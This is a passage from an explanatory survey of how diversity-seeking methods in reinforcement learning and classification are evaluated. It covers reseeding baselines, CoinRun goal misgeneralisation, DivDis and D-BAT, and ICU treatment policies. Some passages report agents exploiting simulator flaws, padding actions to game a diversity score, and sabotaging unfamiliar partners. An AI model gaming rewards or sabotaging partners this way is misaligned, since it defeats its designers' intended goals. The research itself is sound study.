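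| Average number of strategies among four policies | Ordinary training | RSPO | SMERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers, one defender | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Counter-attack | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Corner | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

RSPO does worse than ordinary training, shown in the first column, in two scenarios, and its lead in the counter-attack is only one extra strategy across three runs. Without that comparison, two strategies from RSPO would look like a modest success. Ordinary training needs no diversity weight and creates no incentive for pointless movement or failure, so a diversity method has to beat it to justify the extra trouble.

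The researchers call reseeding a strong baseline for small populations, because a method's score can then lie only between the baseline and four. They also trained populations of ten with three attackers, where RSPO found 2.3 strategies, DIPG 3.7, SIPO-RBF 4.3 and SIPO-WD 5.7. But they did not report a baseline of ten ordinary runs, which would have found more strategies than four runs did. If an ordinary run ends in strategy i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of distinct strategies in n runs is

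Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

If there were four equally likely strategies, four runs would find 2.7 of them on average, which matches the observed figure, and ten runs would find 3.8. RSPO and DIPG would then again do no better than reseeding, while SIPO-WD would still do much better than reseeding. The true probabilities are unknown, and a few rare strategies would raise the estimate for ten runs.

A baseline without diversity pressure is a fair comparison only if it has the same number of policies, total training and other settings as the diversity method. Masood and Doshi-Velez used random restarts as a comparison in 2019. In the 2022 experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the ordinary runs had different seeds, but RSPO and the other diversity methods all started from the same weights. That setup tests whether diversity pressure can replace random starts, but not whether it adds anything to them.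 Hedayatian and colleagues ran their own code with the diversity weights set to zero and everything else unchanged, which isolates the effect of diversity pressure.

In one experiment, five language models were trained to write mathematical solutions in different styles. A classifier could then tell which model had written a solution 82 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But it also reached 41 per cent on five ordinary models whose average styles were almost identical, so the baseline for the 82 per cent result should be 41 per cent rather than 20.

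How much variety ordinary training produces depends on the task. In the same study, independent runs on simulated walking robots converged on one behaviour. In the Atari game Seaquest, every ordinary policy patrolled near the sea floor. Repulsion pushed some policies into shallower water, and in four of five populations the best policy operated just below the surface and outscored every ordinary one. The researchers had trained the policies to differ in depth, so the spread of depths is weak evidence of real diversity, but the higher scores are separate evidence that the policies near the surface had found a useful strategy.

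The variety also depends on the algorithm. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to make independent runs more alike by having a policy act more randomly wherever its two estimates of future reward disagree. Across 18 control tasks, this reduced the divergence between runs by up to a factor of 100 while keeping returns competitive. A baseline from one algorithm therefore can't be used for another.

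### Testing what the diversity is for

If the searcher wants backup strategies, the most direct check is to see whether the policies cope when something changes. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in grid worlds with several rooms, keys and locked doors. They scored attempts in sets of four by

average return × share of distinct attempts,

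and counted two attempts as distinct if they visited different sets of rooms. The second factor is 0 if all four visited the same rooms. Four identical successes therefore score 0, while one success and three failures in other rooms can score 0.25. With an incentive like that, it was important to test the agents on something else.

The researchers gave each agent up to 160 attempts at each of 50 layouts and recorded the share of layouts it solved at least once. Their agents kept solving more layouts until about 80 attempts, while agents trained by other methods levelled off after about 20 attempts. This is useful evidence of variety but doesn't prove it, because an agent that always tries the same route and succeeds 2 per cent of the time has a 96 per cent chance of solving a layout within 160 attempts.

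They also started the agents in different rooms, so that success required a different route, and gave them one attempt. In one group of tasks, their agents succeeded 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 41.3 per cent for the best other method. An agent could do well on this test by navigating better in general, but not by varying its path in unhelpful ways.

### New routes without wasted steps

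*Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) runs several of these checks on a language model that does household tasks in a text simulation. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and training rewards an attempt for distributing its visits across places differently from the other seven. The model could exploit this by making an unnecessary trip to the fridge and then doing the task the same way as always.

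One task was to put a spray bottle in a cabinet. A model trained only for success took the same route, past a countertop and a dresser, in seven of its eight attempts. The model trained for diversity went straight to the toilet for a bottle in three attempts, checked the countertop first in four, and used the dresser in one. Its diversity score was 0.318, compared with 0.118 for the model trained only for success.

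The researchers then checked what produced the higher score. Each model succeeded in all eight of its attempts, and none of the 16 attempts included an invalid action or a second visit to the same place. The three direct routes were one action shorter than the usual one. Once the agent had found a bottle, it always finished the task the same way, so only the search varied. The paper prints all 16 action sequences, so readers can check this.

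These results come from a single task that the researchers picked as an illustration. Over 1,024 attempts at 128 tasks, success fell slightly, from 91.6 to 90.5 per cent, and the average length of successful attempts grew from 9.2 to 9.7 steps. With a larger diversity weight, success was 90.0 per cent and the average length fell to 8.1 steps, so longer attempts can't explain the higher diversity there. Another version, which rewarded different mixtures of action types, lowered success to 86.8 per cent. Each figure comes from one training run, with no repeats under other random seeds, so a one-point gap could be due to chance.

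Fu, Cao and colleagues also tested whether the new routes were useful. Without looking at the models' results, they chose 15 tasks in which the object could come from either of two kinds of place, and confirmed by replay that both solutions worked. In one test they told the agent to avoid one kind of place, and in the other they made that kind unavailable without warning.

| Success rate | Trained only for success | Trained for diversity |
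|---|---|---|
| Original task | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Told to avoid a place | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Place unavailable | 77.9% | 85.4% |

The model trained for diversity did slightly worse on the original tasks but clearly better when it needed an alternative. This result is stronger evidence of useful variety than the diversity score, but it also comes from only one training run of each kind.

### Swapping in another policy's actions

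None of these checks tests whether a particular disagreement between two policies matters. No published check appears to do this, so the procedure below is an untested suggestion. It adapts two methods for explaining a single policy. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) makes a policy take a default action in selected states and records whether it still meets a condition, such as earning at least 75 per cent of its maximum reward. *Causal policy ranking* (2021) keeps a policy's most important decisions, replaces the rest with random actions and measures how much of the reward remains.

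In the adapted version, the replacement actions come from the second policy:

1. Run policies A and B from the same start and list the steps at which their actions differ.
2. Replay A's episode, use B's action at one of those steps, and then let A continue.
3. Record the return and the outcome, such as which door the robot used.
4. Repeat this for the other steps and for groups of steps, and then exchange the roles of A and B.

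If A and B differ only in the lamp, no swap changes the door or the return, so the difference is trivial. Suppose instead that both robots walk straight ahead for four steps, and then A turns left and B turns right. Swapping in B's turn leaves A with too few steps to reach the left door, and its return falls to 0.

The check can make a real difference look trivial if A has enough spare steps to correct the wrong turn and still use the left door. Swapping several turns together reduces this risk. A may also fail after a harmless swap just because it has never trained in the resulting state, so a failure needs a closer look before it counts as evidence of a different strategy.

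### Which check catches which failure

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Return over new episodes | Policies that fail or scored well by luck | Trivial differences, simulator exploits and sabotage |
| Clustering by outcome, such as passing route | Lamp changes, duplicate actions and idle players | Any difference the clusters leave out, and failures that form their own cluster |
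| Human viewing | Near-copies, visible exploits and players who block each other | Rare behaviour, small differences, and anything in a population too large to watch |
| Ordinary training from fresh seeds | Variety that needed no diversity pressure | Whether the variety is useful, and faults that affect both populations |
| Changed environments, such as blocked routes or varied physics | Backups that don't work, and some exploits | Exploits that survive the change, and alternatives that the change doesn't require |
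| Unfamiliar partners | Policies that work only with copies of themselves, and differences that don't affect teamwork | Whether a low score comes from sabotage or from a clash between sensible conventions |
| Swapping in another policy's actions (**suggested here, untested**) | Different actions that change neither the return nor the outcome | Strategies spread over many steps, and policies that fail only because a swap puts them in a strange state |

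The partner check needs a follow-up for low scores, such as the count of deliberately bad card plays that exposed sabotage in Hanabi.

An exploit can pass more of these checks than a lamp change can. The robot that leaves through the crack in the wall passes the return check and forms its own outcome cluster. Ordinary runs from fresh seeds may never find the crack, and the policy would then look like the search's best discovery until someone watched a recording or rebuilt the wall.

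## When a degenerate policy is mistaken for an alternative hypothesis

If several policies earn the same return in training, a researcher can list them as alternative hypotheses about what an agent might have learned there. An alternative hypothesis is a goal or rule other than the intended one that fits the training rewards equally well. The list is useful because, according to a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, training that doesn't distinguish between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. But a degenerate policy makes the list longer without representing another goal.

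### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Only the coin earned points, but an agent that just ran to the end did as well as one that looked for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

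At least three goals fit the training levels: get the coin, move right, and reach the wall. To separate "move right" from "reach the wall", the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which fits "move right". But the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So two networks that trained together on the same reward had learned to depend on different features of the level.

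Adding a few training levels that distinguish between the goals can prevent the problem. In the 2021 experiments, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents in a replication learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define such levels exactly. Let R be the intended goal and R̃ a proxy, such as "move right". A level does not distinguish them if every policy that is optimal for R̃ is also optimal for R:

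argmax V(π; R̃) ⊆ argmax V(π; R),

where V is the expected return of policy π under each goal. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and a share α of the training levels distinguishes the goals. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere is optimal in all the other levels, so it loses at most α on average. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best return, this one passes whenever α ≤ ε. With a best return of 1, a return floor of 0.9 likewise admits a policy whose goal fails completely in a tenth of the training levels.

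In two of the three maze games, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal unless at least about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third game, the threshold was about 1 per cent. The researchers also tried methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, and these usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. The most flexible method still performed well with only one distinguishing level in 100,000 if it was given the exact best return for each level. When it had to estimate the best return, it did worse than ordinary training in one of the games.

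A list of candidate goals based only on the current task may be incomplete. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that the second object didn't have. Someone who looked only at the final reward would have missed these candidate goals.

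### Four ways to misread a policy

Seven CoinRun policies that all run to the end of the level but jump at slightly different moments can get a high diversity score without representing seven different hypotheses. *REALITrees* (2026), which concerns committees of classifiers, warns that near-identical members make redundant predictions and fail to show where other plausible hypotheses would disagree. If two of the policies had different goals, they should behave differently in some situation. If they still do the same thing when the coin, the wall and the end of the level are in different places, the difference in jump timing is not evidence of separate goals.

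An incompetent policy can appear to be pursuing a goal. For example, a robot that spends every episode in a corner seems to have the corner as its goal. Any policy can be explained this way, because it is optimal for a reward function that rewards exactly the actions it takes. Moving the robot's starting point tests the explanation. If the robot no longer reaches the corner, the corner probably wasn't its goal.

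Langosco and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. For a trajectory τ, they compare

p_goal(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_rule(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d), summed over fixed policies d with no assumed goal,

where η is the weight given to each possibility in advance. In a small grid world, one policy walked reliably to the place where the goal used to be. Its −log p was 14.1 under the goals and 30 under the fixed policies, so a goal explained its behaviour far better. Another policy had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting position changed. Its figures were 72 and 69, which favour the explanation without a goal. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

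Sabotage is easy to mistake for another convention, since both lower the score with unfamiliar partners. Pairing the policy with a partner that follows the supposed convention but omits the handshake can tell them apart. If a robot's convention is "use the left door", it should cooperate with a partner that heads for the left door without flashing its lamp. If it blocks that partner, a clash of conventions can't explain the blocking. The robot might instead have learned "help only partners that flash". That rule fits the self-play rewards, but the cross-play penalty encouraged it. The task reward alone gives no reason to block strangers, so the policy is poor evidence of what ordinary training would produce.

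An exploit can be harder to dismiss, because the policy may be competent and consistent. A robot that heads for the crack in the wall from any starting point seems to be trying to reach the crack. Repairing the wall tests this. If the robot then leaves by a door, its goal was probably to get out. If it keeps pushing at the repaired spot, it may have learned to go to that spot. An agent trained in the faulty simulator could well learn either rule, so the exploit is worth recording. But it isn't evidence of another way to do the task in a real room.

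### Ten policies and three hypotheses

Suppose a search returns ten policies for CoinRun, all different by the search's own measure. A researcher tests them on a level with the coin on a ledge halfway along and a permeable wall at the end.

| Policies | Behaviour in the test level | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Run past the coin and through the wall, with different jumps | Move right |
| 8 | Runs past the coin and stops at the wall | Reach the wall |
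| 9 | Climbs to the coin | Get the coin |
| 10 | Gets stuck at the first obstacle, as in training | None |

The set contains three hypotheses, including the intended goal. The researcher can't conclude that ordinary training would produce "move right" seven times in ten, because the search had to return ten policies and varying the jumps was an easy way to satisfy its measure. If the researcher had asked for twenty policies, the search might have returned seventeen that move right, raising their share from 70 to 85 per cent with no change in ordinary training. The share can also understate how often ordinary training produces "move right". In the 2021 experiments, ordinary training led to "move right" consistently across random seeds, and diversity pressure might have pushed some of those policies towards something else.

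Estimating the true frequency requires ordinary runs from fresh seeds. If the agent moves right in 70 of 100 runs, the estimate is 70 per cent with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Estimating the frequency of rare goals takes many more runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 512 agents to reach a white line in a maze, changing only the random seed. Only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If the true frequency is 1 in 512, a hundred ordinary runs have an 82 per cent chance of missing this behaviour. A diversity search might find it sooner, but wouldn't show how rare it is.

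### Testing a supposed goal

The test level separates the ten policies because each candidate goal requires different behaviour there. With enough such levels, a researcher can check whether a policy pursues its supposed goal competently and consistently, and whether this holds across retraining.

Competence should be measured without assuming which goal the policy has. Ramanauskas and Şimşek placed agents in small mazes with two objects and measured how many steps they took to reach either one. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average, while a random agent took 96. If an agent takes 90 steps and usually ends up at the gem, that is weak evidence that it was looking for gems.

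Showing that a policy consistently pursues an object requires many trials and a base rate, because the policy can reach the object by accident. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained with the coin always at the end collected it in 59.13 per cent of test levels. This is weak evidence that the agent had partly learned to seek coins, because a baseline agent collected the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, and the trained agent's small advantage could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In the two-object mazes, an agent on its way to one object crossed an invisible second object about 20 per cent of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object 80 per cent of the time as a full preference.

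An agent may also have a ranking of objects instead of a single goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* tests for this by giving every object a score and predicting that an agent chooses A over B with probability

σ(score(A) − score(B)),

where σ converts any number into a probability. Each agent faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the rest. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A would not fit any set of scores, and it would be harder to describe its behaviour as the pursuit of a goal.

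Retraining with only the random seed changed shows whether the same goal appears again. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, then let them choose between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. Most agents chose the gem when the line was red, as if they had learned to look for yellow, but many chose the line when it was green, as if they had learned its shape.

The researchers concluded that both explanations were largely wrong. The agents received images as red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green. Depending on the seed, some agents had apparently learned to detect the line through the red channel and others through the green. An agent's choice between red and green lines explained about 56 per cent of the variation in its choices between the yellow gem and the red line, so something else also played a part. A test designed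 to separate colour from shape could easily have missed this, because it can only compare goals its designers have thought of.

If a goal doesn't reappear after retraining, the original policy may still have it. Its absence only means the next training run is less likely to produce it.

### Variants that differ only outside training

Counting the seven CoinRun policies as one hypothesis assumes that they would also behave alike in other situations. Suppose the robot's room has a sign that always points to the left door in training. One robot just walks left, while another turns its camera towards the sign at the first step and then walks left. A strict filter would treat the turn as jitter and discard the second robot as a duplicate, even though the turn is the only visible evidence in training that this robot follows a different rule. If someone reverses the sign, the second robot goes right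 and the first still goes left.

Sometimes policies differ in ways that their behavior doesn't show. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained networks from different random seeds to imitate the same optimal policy. They then used a model checker, a program that works through all the relevant states a policy can reach, to find networks that behaved identically. Some of these networks still relied on different features of the state. For example, one policy might depend mostly on its fuel level and another on its position. When the environment changed, groups of these policies were more robust than individual ones.

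This is a good reason not to delete apparent duplicates, but it doesn't make every network a separate hypothesis. Networks trained from different seeds almost always differ internally, and many of those differences may never affect their behavior. One compromise is to count the seven CoinRun policies as one hypothesis for now, but keep all seven and run them in every new test level. If one behaves differently from the rest, it becomes a fourth hypothesis. A researcher who had kept only one of the seven at random would have had a six in seven chance of discarding it. Keeping all seven does mean that each new test takes seven times as many runs for that group.

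### Classifiers trained to disagree

Researchers in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, have also trained models to represent different hypotheses. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a training set of photographs in which cows always stand on grass and camels on sand. A classifier can label every photograph correctly by recognising either the animal or the background.

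DivDis trains several classifiers to fit the labelled photographs while making their predictions on unlabelled ones as statistically independent as possible. The unlabelled photographs might include a cow in a desert. Someone then labels a few of the images on which the classifiers disagree most, and the method keeps the classifier that does best on them. These images play the same role as the CoinRun levels that separate two goals.

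When DivDis was trained on bird photographs whose backgrounds always matched their labels, it was 82.4 per cent accurate on its worst group of images, compared with 36.0 per cent for the best member of an ordinary ensemble. The ordinary classifiers had probably all learned to use the background, so there was no better one to choose. This is a strong argument for diversity pressure, since changing the random seed alone may produce only the easiest hypothesis.

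Disagreement can be uninformative, however. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT, which trains a second classifier to contradict the first on unlabelled examples. With two classes, the second classifier minimises

−ln[p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)],

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first classifier gives to class 0, and so on. This loss is zero when both classifiers are certain and give opposite answers. The intention is to make the second classifier find a different feature. But as Lee and colleagues point out, a classifier can reverse all of another's answers on the unlabelled examples while relying on the same feature.

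Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, prove that a diversification method can return a degenerate classifier as its alternative hypothesis in a simple two-dimensional task. If the misleading feature gives the right answer on half the unlabelled examples, D-BAT's second classifier is the first with its answers reversed, while a sequential version of DivDis finds the intended rule. If the misleading feature is wrong on every unlabelled example, D-BAT finds the intended rule and DivDis doesn't. In tests on images, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data did not suit the method.

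They also prove that for m test examples with two classes, there is a set of 2m − 1 classifiers in which no two agree on more than half the examples and none gets more than half of them right. In practice, training more classifiers didn't help. The best D-BAT classifier on the bird photographs, for example, had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1 per cent whether the researchers trained two classifiers or five. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a method that trains classifiers to disagree on only some of the unlabelled examples.

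A similar search for policies could require equal return in training and different behaviour in new levels without rewards. But a policy that fell over in the new levels would meet both requirements, so the search would also have to check that policies are competent there.

### Treatments for clinicians to review

Someone may want several policies to choose from without asking what goals they represent. In 2019, Masood and Doshi-Velez applied their method to records of 9,860 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. They trained four policies to choose one of 36 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every half hour. On held-out records, the policies had an estimated value of about 9.33, compared with 9.29 for the clinicians' decisions. In one patient's stay, which the researchers used as an example, one policy nearly always chose a low drug dose with a medium amount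 of fluid, while two others gave more weight to higher drug doses. Since the policies had about the same estimated value, the researchers proposed showing all four to clinicians for review.

These policies were trained to make the recorded treatments more probable, with a bonus for giving those treatments different probabilities from earlier policies, so they do not represent four goals that fit the same reward. Because the bonus depends on actions, it could reward a policy for choosing a different dose even when both doses have the same effect on the patient. A clinician may recognise such a difference as trivial, which makes it less harmful here than in a count of hypotheses.

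A dangerous treatment that looks reasonable is a more serious problem. Masood and Doshi-Velez say that diversity is only meaningful above some threshold of quality, but they had to estimate quality by reweighting records of clinicians' past decisions. The more a policy departs from normal practice, the fewer relevant records there are, so the most unusual option may also have the least reliable estimate. Researchers can't give patients an untested treatment to see where two policies differ, the way they can move a coin in a game to see what a policy does.
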